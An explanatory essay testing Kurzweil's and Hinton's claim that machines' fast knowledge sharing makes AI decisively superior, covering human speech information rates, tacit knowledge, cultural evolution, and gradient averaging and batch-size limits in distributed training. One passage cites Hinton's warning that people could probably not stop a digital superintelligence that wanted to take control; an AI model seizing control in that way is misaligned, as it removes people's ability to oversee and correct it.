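# Why machines might share knowledge far more efficiently than humans, and whether this makes AI decisively superior

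## What is the argument, and what would it have to show?

Knowledge sharing between AI models is the transfer of what one model has learned to another, so that the second does not have to learn it from scratch. Engineers can often do this by copying a file. A person who has learned to read X-rays can only explain the skill, write it down or demonstrate it, and the next person still has to learn it. Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and futurist, and Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, have both argued that this difference helps make machine intelligence superior to human intelligence.

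### Kurzweil's list of reasons

Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, predicted that machine intelligence would overtake human intelligence, and merge with it, in the first half of this century. His argument about sharing knowledge is in the fifth chapter, under the heading "Robotics: Strong AI". He wrote that a person's knowledge consists of patterns of connections between brain cells, together with the concentrations of the chemicals that carry signals between them. Nobody can copy those patterns from one head to another, so people have to use language, which is slow, whereas machines can readily share what they know. Kurzweil also credited language with setting humans apart from other animals and making technology possible.

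His next reason is that human skills developed only where evolution encouraged them, which left people good at telling faces apart, identifying objects and recognising speech sounds, but poorly suited to tasks such as finding patterns in financial data. This is a claim about what brains can learn, and it could be false even if everything he wrote about sharing were true.

Kurzweil gave several more reasons. Machines can pool their computing power and memory more easily than people can combine their efforts, and he expected the internet to become a grid from which users could assemble a supercomputer on demand. Machines remember billions of facts exactly. By his reckoning, their speed for a given price was doubling every year, while the brain's speed stays the same. In the book's opening chapter, reproduced in The Kurzweil Library's *The Six Epochs* (2005), he estimated that the basic operations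 of brain cells are several million times slower than those of electronic circuits. Machines will be able to read everything that people put on the Web, whereas no one has grasped all of science for hundreds of years. A machine can also work at its best all the time and combine top-level skills that people almost never combine, such as composing music and designing transistors. Sharing comes first among these six or seven reasons, depending on how one counts, but Kurzweil did not rank them.

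His conclusion is conditional. Once a computer matches the subtlety and range of human intelligence, he wrote, "it will necessarily soar past it". Sharing is part of his explanation of why machines would not stay level with people. He relied on faster hardware and reverse-engineering the brain to explain how machines would reach that level in the first place. He also conceded that they would not begin to soar past human intelligence immediately.

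Kurzweil made the same prediction in nearly the same words in a shorter version, *The Coming Merging of Mind and Machine* (Scientific American, 2008), this time giving only sharing as the reason. He wrote that if he learns French, he cannot download his French to you, but machines will be able to pass what they learn to billions of other machines immediately.

Kurzweil's own company trained one set of research computers to recognise speech, and hundreds of thousands of customers then loaded the finished patterns onto their own machines. He concluded from this that only one AI has to master each skill. In his example, a system that has finished learning passes its knowledge to systems that haven't learned the skill themselves. Hinton's argument is about many machines that learn at the same time and pool the results as they go. Following it requires some knowledge of how neural networks learn.

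### How a neural network learns, and how its learning can move

A neural network is a program made up of many simple units with connections between them. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly activity in one unit pushes the next to switch on. The weights hold what the network has learned. In a podcast interview transcribed by The Singju Post (2025), Hinton described one unit as casting 2.4 votes for another to turn on, then 2.5 after a little learning.

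Where does the extra 0.1 come from? During training, a language model receives a stretch of text and predicts the next word. The training software compares the prediction with the word that really came next and measures the error. A procedure that goes by the name of backpropagation then works backwards through the network from that error and calculates, for every weight, which way to nudge it and how hard. The resulting list of small changes, the ones that would reduce the error, is the gradient. (Textbooks usually define the gradient with the opposite sign and subtract it.) The software applies a fraction of each change:

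new weight = old weight + step size × that weight's entry in the gradient

Then it moves on to more text, and repeats the cycle an enormous number of times.

After training, the developer normally freezes the weights and puts the model to use. The model can draw on anything in the text it is currently processing, including a fact the user mentioned a minute ago, but the conversation doesn't change the weights. So the lasting learning that Kurzweil and Hinton have in mind happens in training, unless someone arranges otherwise.

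Copies are models with the same design and weights, running on different hardware. Because their weights are identical, a change worked out for one weight in one copy also makes sense for that weight in every other copy. Suppose a certain weight is 2.4 in two copies. One copy processes chemistry papers, and its gradient implies an increase of 0.1. The other processes court rulings, and its gradient implies an increase of 0.3. The software averages the two increases and sets the weight to 2.6 in both copies. It does the same for all the other weights, so each copy now reflects text that only the other one processed. Passing on learning by sending weights or gradients between copies is called weight sharing.

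Weight sharing in this simple form needs identical networks. If two models differ in design, the five-millionth weight in one has no counterpart in the other, and averaging them would produce nonsense. Developers can still transfer what one model has learned through distillation, which means giving both models the same inputs and training the second to imitate the first's outputs. Only outputs pass from the first model to the second, whose weights change through its own training.

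Hinton thinks people teach each other in roughly this second way. On the podcast, he said a listener's brain tries to work out how to change its connections so that it would also have produced the speaker's next word. After "fish and", a listener learns next to nothing from "chips", but learns more from "cucumber" and wonders why the speaker said it. He called the model simplistic and added that nobody knows how a real brain gets the signal to strengthen or weaken a connection.

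A bit is the amount of information in the answer to one evenly balanced yes-or-no question. Twenty such answers are enough to pick out one item from about a million. A word the listener could have predicted carries almost no bits, and the more surprising a word is, the more it carries. Hinton estimates that a sentence holds perhaps 100 bits and that people convey 10 bits a second at best. At that rate, a sentence takes ten seconds.

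### Hinton's version

In the abstract of his 2023 talk *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, Hinton starts his argument by observing that digital computers keep software separate from the machine that runs it. This is expensive, because manufacturers have to build chips very precisely and the chips use a lot of energy, all so that any of them will carry out the same instructions in the same way. But it means the same model can run on physically different machines. Hinton calls such a model immortal because, even if all those machines were destroyed, engineers could recover it by loading a saved copy of the weights onto new ones.

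The alternative Hinton described is a low-power analog computer that learns to exploit the quirks of its own circuits. It would need far less energy, but its knowledge would be useful only in those circuits and would be lost when they failed. He calls this mortal computation, and brains do it. He said on the podcast that knowing every connection strength in another person's brain would not help him, because his own neurons work slightly differently and are connected differently. A younger analog computer could still learn from an older one by mimicking its outputs, but he described this kind of education as "a slow and painful process".

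On this account, human knowledge is lost at death and slow to teach because it depends on one particular body. Knowledge stored as a list of numbers can outlast the hardware it runs on and be copied intact to other machines, but computing this way uses more energy.

The next step in the argument is that thousands of identical models can each process a different set of data and average their weight changes. According to the 2023 abstract, this is why chatbots such as OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's Gemini could learn thousands of times more than any one person. Hinton added on the podcast that such a model does this with far fewer connections than a human brain has, about a trillion against some 100 trillion by his estimate.

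Hinton's estimate of the advantage has varied. The abstract for his talk on 2 June 2025, on the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture* page, describes digital models as "millions of times more efficient than us at sharing information". In the podcast, which came out two weeks later, he said billions, based on rates of trillions of bits a second for machines and ten for people. (Those rates give a ratio of at least a hundred billion.) He returned to the subject a year later in an interview that Kantrowitz (2026) wrote up in early June in *Nobel Prize Winner Geoffrey Hinton on AI*. In the passage quoted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, he said that copies with a trillion connections exchange on the order of a trillion bits when they average their changes, but he gave no rate. These are round numbers for general audiences, and they compare the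 size of the messages.

Like Kurzweil, Hinton has other reasons for his conclusion. The 2023 abstract also cites backpropagation, which handles very large networks better than any learning procedure yet found for analog hardware. By the Bristol lecture, he was describing sharing as "one reason" that chatbots know so much. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *The ‘godfather of AI’ says we’re not just creating new beings* that Hinton, speaking at a conference in New York in May 2026, predicted that AI would become much more intelligent than people. The reasons he gave were that a model can learn from its failures on mathematical problems it sets itself, and from contradictions it finds among its own beliefs. A single model could do both without sharing anything with other models.

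The two men's forecasts have also drawn closer. Kurzweil's book predicted that strong AI would arrive around 2029, by which he meant AI that exceeds human intelligence. In a July 2025 interview, Hinton said he was worried that this date might be right, according to the session report in Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025).

### The argument in steps

Neither Kurzweil nor Hinton set the argument out premise by premise. To get from fast sharing to decisive superiority, it needs at least these five:

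1. Machines share what they have learned faster than people do. A fair test compares like with like, for instance the time until the receiver can perform the task, on both sides. Setting the time it takes to send a file against the time it takes to earn a degree would not be one.
2. What they share is useful knowledge. Bits measure the length of a message and say nothing of its worth. The transfer has to leave the receiver better at something that matters.
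3. Receivers can integrate it. New knowledge has to work alongside what the receiver already knows, without damaging it, and the effort this takes is the integration cost. Averaging the changes of identical copies sends and integrates in one operation. With models of different design, or with different training behind them, integration is a separate job.
4. People or machines can coordinate the sharing and check the results. Dividing up the work, exchanging messages and avoiding duplication take time and computation, which is the coordination cost. Establishing that a result is correct before others rely on it is the verification cost. A false result travels as fast as a true one.
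5. The resulting lead is decisive. Whatever advantage remains after all these costs has to be large enough, and broad enough, that people could not make it up.

Together, the first four premises imply a net gain from sharing. The fifth concerns the size of that gain, and someone could accept the other four and still reject it. For example, a company whose offices exchange information faster than its rivals' do has an advantage, but the rivals may stay in business for decades. Kurzweil's remark about financial data is not one of the premises. If it is right, it lends some support to the fifth, because it adds to the kinds of work in which people start at a disadvantage.

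The argument also has a weaker and a stronger version. In the weaker version, faster sharing is one of several advantages, including speed and exact memory, that together put machines ahead. Kurzweil's 2005 list is an example. In the stronger version, faster sharing is enough by itself. Kurzweil's 2008 article comes close to this, as does Hinton's podcast interview, in which he set out to explain why digital intelligence is superior and talked about identical copies, what they can exchange and how they can survive the loss of their hardware. The stronger version is more interesting to test because it is a definite claim about what sharing can do alone.

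### What "decisively superior" means

An AI would be decisively superior if it were so far ahead across most important tasks that people, with their institutions and tools, could not compete or catch up. As Hinton says, people will never again be a match for chess programs, but that lead is limited to chess. Even a model that beat most professionals at many separate tasks would not be decisively superior if people kept the edge in enough of the remaining important work, or if they could close the gap by reorganising or building better tools.

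Including institutions and tools means comparing an AI with organised groups of people and their equipment, rather than with one person working from memory. Hinton often makes the narrower comparison, as when he says that a chatbot knows thousands of times more than "any one person". But no one person knows how to run a hospital. Hospitals rely on specialists, records, journals, software and a division of labour that people have built up over generations, and an AI would have to outperform all of these working together. Hinton describes superintelligence as an AI much smarter than you and better than you at almost all things, which covers the breadth of the lead but leaves out both institutions and the possibility of catching up. Kurzweil compared machines specifically with "unenhanced" humans. He expected scientists and engineers to amplify their own minds with machine intelligence, so on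 his forecast the people left behind would be those who chose not to.

Decisive superiority also differs from a decisive strategic advantage, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* as a lead in technology and other resources big enough for its holder to achieve complete domination of the world. Bostrom's term describes one holder's power over everyone else, including rival AI systems. A government might gain such an advantage from a single weapon while its machines remained mediocre at most things. Conversely, AI systems could outclass people at nearly all important work while a dozen companies and states each owned some of them and none could dominate the rest. Hinton's 2023 warning that people could probably not stop a digital superintelligence that wanted to take control is about power in Bostrom's sense. Faster sharing would support that warning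 only with further premises about what such a system wants and what it has the means to do.

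## How fast can people pass on what they know?

Hinton's figures for people, about 100 bits in a sentence and 10 bits a second at best, are round numbers from an interview. Linguists and neuroscientists have since published measurements, most of them within a factor of four or five of his figures. These are hard to interpret because a bit of speech can be very useful to a listener or no use at all.

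### Counting the bits

Coupé, Oh and colleagues (2019), in *Different languages, similar encoding efficiency*, recorded 170 people reading aloud the same 15 short texts, translated into 17 languages. They divided the number of syllables in each text by the reading time, leaving out pauses longer than 150 milliseconds. The average was 6.63 syllables a second.

Syllables, like words, carry more bits the harder they are to predict. If p is the probability of a syllable given the one before it, then

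bits in the syllable = log₂(1/p)

so a syllable with a 1 in 32 chance carries 5 bits, and one with a 1 in 256 chance carries 8. Coupé and colleagues estimated these probabilities from large collections of written text. The average ran from 4.8 bits a syllable in Basque to 8.0 in Vietnamese. Multiplying it by the syllables per second gives the information rate, which came to about 39 bits a second. The languages differed less in this rate than in speed, because people talk faster where each syllable carries less. All 17 languages come from Europe and Asia, and a reader commenting on Language Log's *Speed vs. efficiency in speech production and reception* (2019) objected that the sample left out several of the world's largest language families.

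A bigger problem for measuring how much a listener learns is that the method takes account only of the previous syllable within the same word. In "fish and chips", it counts "chips" at full value, although the listener expected it.

Bergey and DeDeo (2024), in *From "um" to "yeah"*, dealt with this by using a language model to estimate how predictable each word was from more than half a minute of preceding talk. Across some 55,000 twelve-word stretches of real English conversation, speech averaged 4 bits a word and 13 bits a second. More than a tenth of the words carried less than half a bit. The true figure could be lower, since people can also use gestures and surroundings to predict words, or higher if listeners' attention wanders. At 4 bits a word, Hinton's 100-bit sentence would be 25 words long and take under eight seconds to say. That is long for conversation, but his estimate is about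 the right size.

Hinton's 10 bits a second matches a wider survey. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, wanted to know how much information a person can turn into behaviour of any kind. For a given task, they worked out how many bits it takes to pick out what the person did from everything the person might have done, and divided by the time. They counted only differences that matter to the task, so a typist who hits a key a little harder hasn't done anything different. An expert typist manages 120 words a minute, which is 10 characters a second at 5 characters a word. English is so predictable that each character carries only about 1 bit, so typing comes to 10 bits a second. Other tasks in the survey gave similar results:

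| Task | Basis of the calculation | Bits a second |
|---|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits (world record) | 1,467 digits in 5 minutes | 4.9 |
| Inspecting a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded | 65 bits in 5.5 seconds | 11.8 |
| Following a narrated presentation | 160 words a minute | 13 |
| Memorising the order of a pack of cards | 226 bits in 12.74 seconds | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 7 to 9 letters each time the eyes pause | 28 to 45 |

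Ten bits a second is a round number for a range that runs from about 5 to 50. The survey also lists Coupé and colleagues' figure of 39 bits a second, but Zheng and Meister consider it too high because it ignores much of the redundancy in language. Zheng and Meister's own figure for reading also looks high. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) cites an average reading speed of 238 words a minute for non-fiction, which is about 20 bits a second using the conversion Zheng and Meister applied to typing.

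Zheng and Meister argue that thought is not much faster than speech or movement, so slow tongues and fingers don't set the limit. They point out that people who solve a Rubik's Cube blindfolded spend about as long studying it beforehand as turning it. If their hands were holding them back, the studying would take far less time.

In a published objection that Xie and Alanwar summarise, the neuroscientists Sauerbrei and Pruszynski accept that the limit appears to hold for deliberate thought, but not for the unconscious control of movement, which on their account carries most of a person's information. Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that counting the signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip would give a vastly higher rate, though he called Zheng and Meister's argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, points out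 that the measurements all come from behaviour, so they don't rule out a faster stream of plans or ideas inside the head. Such a stream wouldn't help anyone teach, since nobody else could receive it. The objection about movement matters more here, because much of what a pianist or a surgeon knows is control of movement, which is also what they find hardest to put into words.

Hinton puts the rate for machines at trillions of bits a second. By that figure, people are far slower whether they manage 10 bits a second or 40.

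### Why a few bits can be enough

Suppose a doctor is treating a woman who is exhausted, with low blood pressure, low sodium and skin that has darkened for no obvious reason. A colleague reads the notes and asks, "Could it be Addison's?" If the doctor had considered 1,000 diagnoses equally likely, naming one conveys about 10 bits, or a second's worth at Zheng and Meister's rate. The doctor remembers that in Addison's disease the adrenal glands make too little of certain hormones, sees that this would explain all four signs, and that afternoon orders a hormone test and changes the treatment.

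A first-year student who overhears the question learns that something called Addison's exists. Teaching the student enough to act on it might take a 10,000-word chapter. At 4 bits a word, that is 40,000 bits, or about 50 minutes of talk at the conversational rate. The chapter would be useless to a student who didn't already know what a hormone does.

The colleague's question carried so few bits because the doctor already knew nearly everything it referred to. Xie and Alanwar describe a word as an index into a codebook, a lookup table that speaker and listener share. The table holds the content, so the speaker only has to send the index. They cite an experiment in which pairs of people repeatedly described abstract shapes to each other. One shape was first described as a person ice skating with both arms stuck out in front, and after several rounds as just "the ice skater". Chess masters remember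 positions in a similar way, as familiar chunks that novices don't have.

People can communicate this briefly because they have already spent years learning. By the age of 20, according to figures that Xie and Alanwar collected, a native speaker of American English knows about 42,000 words, not counting inflected forms, and has taken in between 30 million and 400 million words. A specialist then trains for years more. Counting only the bits in the colleague's question leaves out all of this earlier learning.

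People's codebooks also match less well than they suppose. Xie and Alanwar report that a group of 100 people has between 5 and 13 measurably different meanings for a common noun such as "penguin", and that each speaker assumes everyone else shares theirs. A listener can therefore misunderstand a short message without either side noticing.

AI models also learn a codebook from text, so a short prompt can do for a model what the question did for the doctor. Being able to convey a lot in a few words therefore gives people no special advantage over AI.

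### What words leave out

A listener can also receive plenty of bits and still be unable to do anything new. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi used the term tacit knowledge for knowledge that words fail to pass on, and wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that we can know more than we can tell. His best-known example, from *Personal Knowledge* (1958), is riding a bicycle. A cyclist who starts to tip over steers into the fall, along a curve that must be tighter the further the bicycle leans. For a given lean, the curvature is inversely proportional to the square of the speed. Cyclists follow this rule without having heard of it, and memorising it doesn't teach a beginner to ride.

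Jiang explains why direct copying between brains wouldn't solve this. A pattern of brain activity copied from one pianist to another would have to fit the second pianist's hands, muscle control, senses and past practice. This argument goes beyond Hinton's point that no two brains have the same wiring, because even if two brains did, the skill would still depend on the pianist's body.

Less obviously, physicists can have the same trouble with a piece of equipment. In *The TEA Set* (1974), the sociologist Harry Collins followed British laboratories that were trying to build a new kind of laser, which a Canadian defence laboratory had announced in 1970. A TEA ("transversely excited atmospheric") laser sends an electrical discharge across a gas at ordinary atmospheric pressure. The builders were trained scientists who had the published articles, but Collins found nobody who had got one working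 from written accounts alone. Those who succeeded had all been in personal contact with someone who already had a working laser, though such contact did not guarantee success.

One requirement for a working laser was that certain electrical leads be short. Early on, people with working lasers didn't know this, so they couldn't have written it down. A visitor who copied the layout of their apparatus could pick it up without either party realising. Some of the difficulty arose because the laboratories were competitors and didn't always volunteer what they knew. Collins studied a handful of groups working with a young technology, and much of what they struggled with could be written down once someone had understood it. In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), he distinguished knowledge that people haven't spelled out from knowledge that depends on having a human body or living in a society.

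The example of the leads is evidence against the view that the slowness of language is the main obstacle. Even a connection a million times faster between Canada and Britain would have made no difference, because nobody would have thought to send the information. The example also shows why copying a whole model is attractive, since the copy includes even what its developers never noticed.

Good practices spread slowly even within a single company, where secrecy between rivals should matter less. For *Exploring Internal Stickiness* (1996), the management researcher Gabriel Szulanski surveyed people involved in 122 attempts to move a successful practice from one part of a firm to another, across eight companies. He found that the largest obstacles were recipients' lack of the background needed to use the practice, uncertainty about exactly why it worked, and bad relations between the two units.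 The usual explanation had been that employees weren't motivated to share their ideas or adopt other people's.

His evidence comes from questionnaires, so it shows which problems accompanied difficult transfers but can't prove that they caused the difficulty. Still, it fits the case of the doctor and the student. Recipients without the right background need a lot of effort to integrate new knowledge, and sending them the manual faster won't reduce that effort.

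### One teacher, a million learners

So far, this section has considered one person explaining something to another person or a group, but people have long had other ways to share knowledge. A lecturer who speaks at 13 bits a second to a million viewers delivers 13 million bits a second in total, though each viewer gets the same 13. Writing lets people learn from someone who is absent or dead. Euclid's brain was a mortal computer in Hinton's sense, but people have learned geometry from his writing for more than 2,000 years.

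These inventions don't save the learner any time, although publishing reduces the author's effort per reader to almost nothing. At 238 words a minute, a 100,000-word textbook takes seven hours to read, so a million readers spend seven million hours on it, not counting exercises. Schools add the practice and correction that a book can't provide, but each classroom needs a teacher, and every generation has to start again from the beginning.

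The limit on how fast a person can learn also limits how much they can ever know. Zheng and Meister calculated that someone who took in 10 bits a second, day and night for 100 years, would acquire about 30 billion bits, or less than 4 gigabytes. They concede that unconscious learning might add to this, though they have seen no convincing account of how it would add much. So although broadcasting can spread one person's knowledge to many people, a single person can't absorb the combined knowledge of many others.

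This problem is sharper in science, where researchers are supposed to build on everything others have found. Their main tool is the research paper, which Xie and Alanwar describe as compression for slow readers. It turns a branching search into a single story and drops the failed experiments and much of the practical detail. Xie and Alanwar cite tests of a replacement designed for AI agents, a package of runnable files that keeps the dead ends and the raw evidence. With the packages, accuracy on questions about the research rose from 72.4% to 93.7%, but the success rate in reproducing results rose only from 57.4% to 64.4%. So papers do leave out useful information, but restoring it helped much more with answering questions about research than with reproducing it, which is consistent with Collins's account of the laser builders.

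People get round the limit mainly by relying on what others know. Xie and Alanwar borrow an example from the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who noticed that he could use the word "elm" without being able to tell an elm from a beech, because other people could tell them apart. Similarly, the patient with Addison's disease doesn't need to understand hormones if her doctor does, or if her doctor has a colleague who does.

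### The collective brain

Michael Muthukrishna and Joseph Henrich, who study cultural evolution, built a general theory on this kind of dependence. In *Innovation in the Collective Brain* (2016), they argued that new technology comes less from exceptional individuals than from large networks of people who copy one another, make mistakes, and combine ideas that began in different places. A society's rate of innovation then depends on how many people are connected, how accurately they learn from each other, and how much they vary. On this view, an AI should be compared with the whole network, in which a person's 10 bits a second is the speed of one link.

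Xie and Alanwar describe a case in which a network produced something none of its members had. When a school for deaf children in Nicaragua expanded, the children arrived with separate sets of home-made signs. Within two cohorts they had turned these into a language with grammatical structure, and the innovations came from those who had joined as young children.

Henrich had already modeled in 2004 why population size might matter for skills that are hard to copy. Most learners end up a little worse than the expert they imitate, but a few end up better, through luck or a useful mistake, and the next generation copies them. With more learners, the best one is likely to be more skilled, so skill rises in a large population but can decline in a small one. Henrich applied this to Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from mainland Australia more than 10,000 years ago. He argued that its isolated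 population went on to lose bone tools and other complex technology.

Muthukrishna, Henrich and colleagues tested the idea in the laboratory in *Sociality Influences Cultural Complexity* (2014). Participants learned to use image-editing software from the previous "generation" of participants. Over ten generations, performance improved steadily when participants could learn from five predecessors, but not when they could learn from only one. By the last generation, everyone with five teachers outperformed everyone with one.

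In *Population Size Does Not Explain Past Changes in Cultural Complexity* (2016), Krist Vaesen and colleagues challenged the theory's account of history. They argued that its models depend on doubtful assumptions about whom people learn from, and that the archaeological and ethnographic records don't show the expected link between population size and technology. Among hunter-gatherers, the complexity of a group's tools may have more to do with its environment and the risk of going hungry. This is a serious objection to using Tasmania as proof. It is a weaker objection to the experiment, which compared similar groups, although ten rounds of image editing are much simpler than the development of a civilisation. It seems safe to conclude that people learn more from several teachers than from one, but not that population size explains the history of technology.

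The theory also doesn't imply that more sharing is always better. *Partial Connectivity Increases Cultural Accumulation Within Groups* (2016), by Maxime Derex and Robert Boyd, describes an experiment in which participants in a computer game searched for combinations of ingredients that would make a better medicine. Some groups could see all their members' discoveries throughout, while others were split into subgroups with only occasional contact. The fully connected groups tended to settle on the same line of search. The partly connected groups kept several lines going for longer, combined them later, and reached more complex solutions.

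## How do identical copies of a model share what they learn, and how much passes between them?

Identical copies share what they learn by averaging their weight changes. Hinton called this "very democratic" in an interview passage that CEOInterviews published. Developers train nearly all large models this way. The copies exchange enormous messages, but they could learn the same things from messages hundreds of thousands of times smaller if each copy did more computing.

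### Averaging gradients, step by step

Suppose a model has a single weight, w, and predicts y by multiplying x by w. The weight starts at 1, and three copies of the model each get one example. The error is half the squared difference between the prediction and the true y. For the example x = 2, y = 6, the model predicts 2, which is 4 too low, so the error is 8.

For this model, calculus gives the gradient as (wx − y) × x, with the textbook sign, so the software subtracts it.

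| Copy | Example (x, y) | Prediction | Gradient | w if this copy took a step of 0.1 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 2) | 1 | (1 − 2) × 1 = −1 | 1.1 |
| B | (2, 6) | 2 | (2 − 6) × 2 = −8 | 1.8 |
| C | (3, 6) | 3 | (3 − 6) × 3 = −9 | 1.9 |

The three gradients average −6. With a step size of 0.1, every copy moves to 1 − 0.1 × (−6) = 1.6, and the average error over the three examples falls from 4.33 to 1.57. A single model that processed all three examples together would also arrive at 1.6, because it would average the same gradients. The match is exact, apart from rounding, as long as each copy handles the same number of examples. The copies are then identical and can start the next round.

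Averaging dilutes what each copy found. On its own, copy B would have raised its weight by 0.8, but its example contributes only a third of that to the shared change. With 4,000 copies, an example seen by only one would contribute one four-thousandth of the change it would have made alone. In the three-copy case, repeated rounds bring the weight to about 2.29, which fits none of the examples perfectly (A and C fit a weight of 2, and B fits 3). Real networks have billions of weights and can fit far more of their examples, but the effect of a rare fact is still averaged with the effects of everything else in the batch, the set of examples used for one step.

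One common way for software to average a trillion numbers across many machines is to arrange the copies in a ring. With 16 copies, each divides its gradient into 16 parts. The parts travel round the ring, and each copy adds its own numbers to whatever arrives, so that after 15 passes each copy holds the complete total for one part. The totals then go round for another 15 passes so that every copy has all of them. Each copy has now sent 30 parts of one sixteenth each, or 1.875 numbers per weight. *SPICE* (Cagnasso, Kopyshevskiy and colleagues, 2026) gives the same figure for this set-up. The amount each copy sends stays just under two numbers per weight however many copies join, but every step needs all the copies and takes as long as the slowest one.

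*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the most advanced training still largely synchronises the copies at every step. Hinton means this procedure when he writes of thousands of identical agents looking at thousands of datasets, though "agents" may suggest more independence than the copies have. In a single training run, the copies process different portions of one collection of data, the software gives them all the same new weights every few seconds or minutes, and the run produces one model.

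### Why adding copies stops helping

Three copies get through three examples in the time one copy needs for one, but they don't necessarily learn three times as fast. Suppose a single model took the same examples one after another, with a step of 0.1 after each. Its weight would go from 1 to 1.1, then 1.86, then 1.99, ending closer to the best value, 2.29, than the 1.6 the copies reached together. However, it would need three steps in a row to get there, while the copies needed only one.

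Engineers can make up some of the difference by taking larger steps, because an average gradient over several examples is more reliable than the gradient from one. A step size of 0.2 would have moved the copies to 2.2, but 0.4 would have overshot to 3.4. A thousand more copies with similar examples would not have helped, because the gradients from the first three were already all in the direction of a higher w, and the size of the increase needed depends on the shape of the error curve. In a real network the gradient also changes as the weights move, so training takes many steps in sequence, and no copy can begin the next step before the current one ends.

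Researchers call the point of diminishing returns the critical batch size. Up to that size, doubling the batch roughly halves the number of training steps, but beyond it, processing more data in parallel saves little time.

The idea took its present form in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (2018), by Sam McCandlish and colleagues. They proposed estimating the critical size from how much the gradients of individual examples disagree:

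critical batch size ≈ variance of the individual gradients ÷ square of the average gradient

In the one-weight model at w = 1, this ratio is 0.35, so a single example is enough to show which way to change the weight. At w = 2.2, the three gradients are 0.2, −3.2 and 1.8, which nearly cancel, and the ratio is 27. It is worth averaging more examples late in training, when the easy improvements are over. McCandlish and colleagues found their estimate accurate to within about a factor of ten, on tasks whose critical sizes ran from 20 examples to more than 10 million.

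They also modelled the trade-off between time and data, in an equation that Schaipp (2026), in *How to Allocate Your Tokens?*, restates:

(steps ÷ fewest possible steps − 1) × (data ÷ least possible data − 1) = 1

Solving it for different batch sizes gives these figures:

| Batch size, relative to the critical size | Steps, relative to the fewest possible | Data, relative to the least possible |
|---|---|---|
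| 0.1 | 11 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 11 |
| 100 | 1.01 | 101 |

A developer already at the critical size who uses ten times as many copies therefore cuts the number of steps by 45% but has to process 5.5 times as much data. Even an unlimited number of copies could only halve the steps. The equation is a rough guide, since Schaipp points out that it implies a best batch size of one, while with today's training methods the best size grows with the amount of data.

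In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) measured the critical batch size directly, rather than estimating it as the 2018 work had. They restarted training from various saved points of two open models, with 1 billion and 7 billion weights, using several batch sizes. They took the critical size to be the largest batch that did as well as the smaller ones after 2 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). It was close to zero at the start of training, rose quickly, and levelled off at about 4,096 documents of 4,096 tokens each, or 17 million tokens, for both models. The 2018 method underestimated it by several orders of magnitude. Merrill and colleagues then trained the smaller model to a slightly better result in 43% fewer steps by starting with small batches and doubling the batch size two times as the critical size rose.

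The critical size depends on the amount of training data and hardly at all on the size of the model, as Bergsma, Dey and colleagues found in *Power Lines* (2025). *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) quotes a law that Zhang and colleagues fitted to earlier experiments, in which both quantities are in tokens:

critical batch size = 22.91 × (training data)^0.47

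For 10 trillion tokens, the law gives batches of about 30 million tokens, though that extrapolates far beyond small experiments. The training method matters too. For a run on 10.4 billion tokens, the law gives batches of 1.2 million. But *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) describes a run of that length, with a different training method, in which batches of 2 million did almost as well as much smaller ones.

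The exponent implies that with ten times as much text, developers can make good use of only about three times as many copies, so training takes more than three times as long however much hardware they have. A similar limit appears in reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from a score. In the experiments in *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), larger batches reduced the number of training steps in proportion to their size, except at the two largest sizes, 2,048 and 4,096, where the savings were less than proportional.

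If each copy handles one document per step, Merrill and colleagues' plateau allows for about 4,000 copies. Hinton's "thousands" is therefore realistic, but a million copies averaging their gradients at every step would mostly waste their computing. Developers in a hurry accept some waste. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) notes that a larger batch can still produce a better model by a fixed deadline, despite using data less efficiently, because it gets through more data in that time. The limit applies only to copies that are learning together. Any number of machines can load the finished weights, as Kurzweil's speech-recognition customers did.

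### Synchronising less often

Averaging at every step requires very fast connections. Links inside data centres carry hundreds of billions of bits a second, while ordinary internet connections carry hundreds of millions, according to *Communication-Efficient LLM Adaptation over Decentralized GPU Meshes* (2026). To train one model in several places, developers therefore let the copies train separately for a while between averages.

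In the one-weight model, averaging less often gives a slightly worse result. If each copy takes two steps alone, A reaches 1.19, B reaches 2.28 and C reaches 1.99, and the average is 1.82. Averaging after each step would bring them all to 1.92. The results differ because each copy working alone takes its second step from its own weight, without what the others have just learned.

In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind published a method called DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication". Each site trains its own copy of the model for a set number of steps, perhaps 100, and then sends the change in its weights. The software averages these changes and uses the result as a gradient for one further step, which also keeps some of the direction of previous such steps. This extra step gives a much better model than simply averaging the weights, according to *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient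 Distributed Pre-training* (2026), from a Google team. Synchronising every 100 steps instead of every step cuts the traffic between sites by a factor of about 100.

The longer the copies wait between averaging, the worse the model performs. *Distributed Low-Communication Training with Decoupled Momentum Optimization* (2025) tested this with a small language model on two machines. It measured perplexity, which reflects how uncertain the model is about the next token, so lower is better. Perplexity was 34.1 with averaging at every step, 35.4 with averaging every 128 steps and 36.4 with averaging every 512. Compressing the 128-step updates cut total traffic from 94 to 6.7 gigabytes and barely changed perplexity, which was 35.5.

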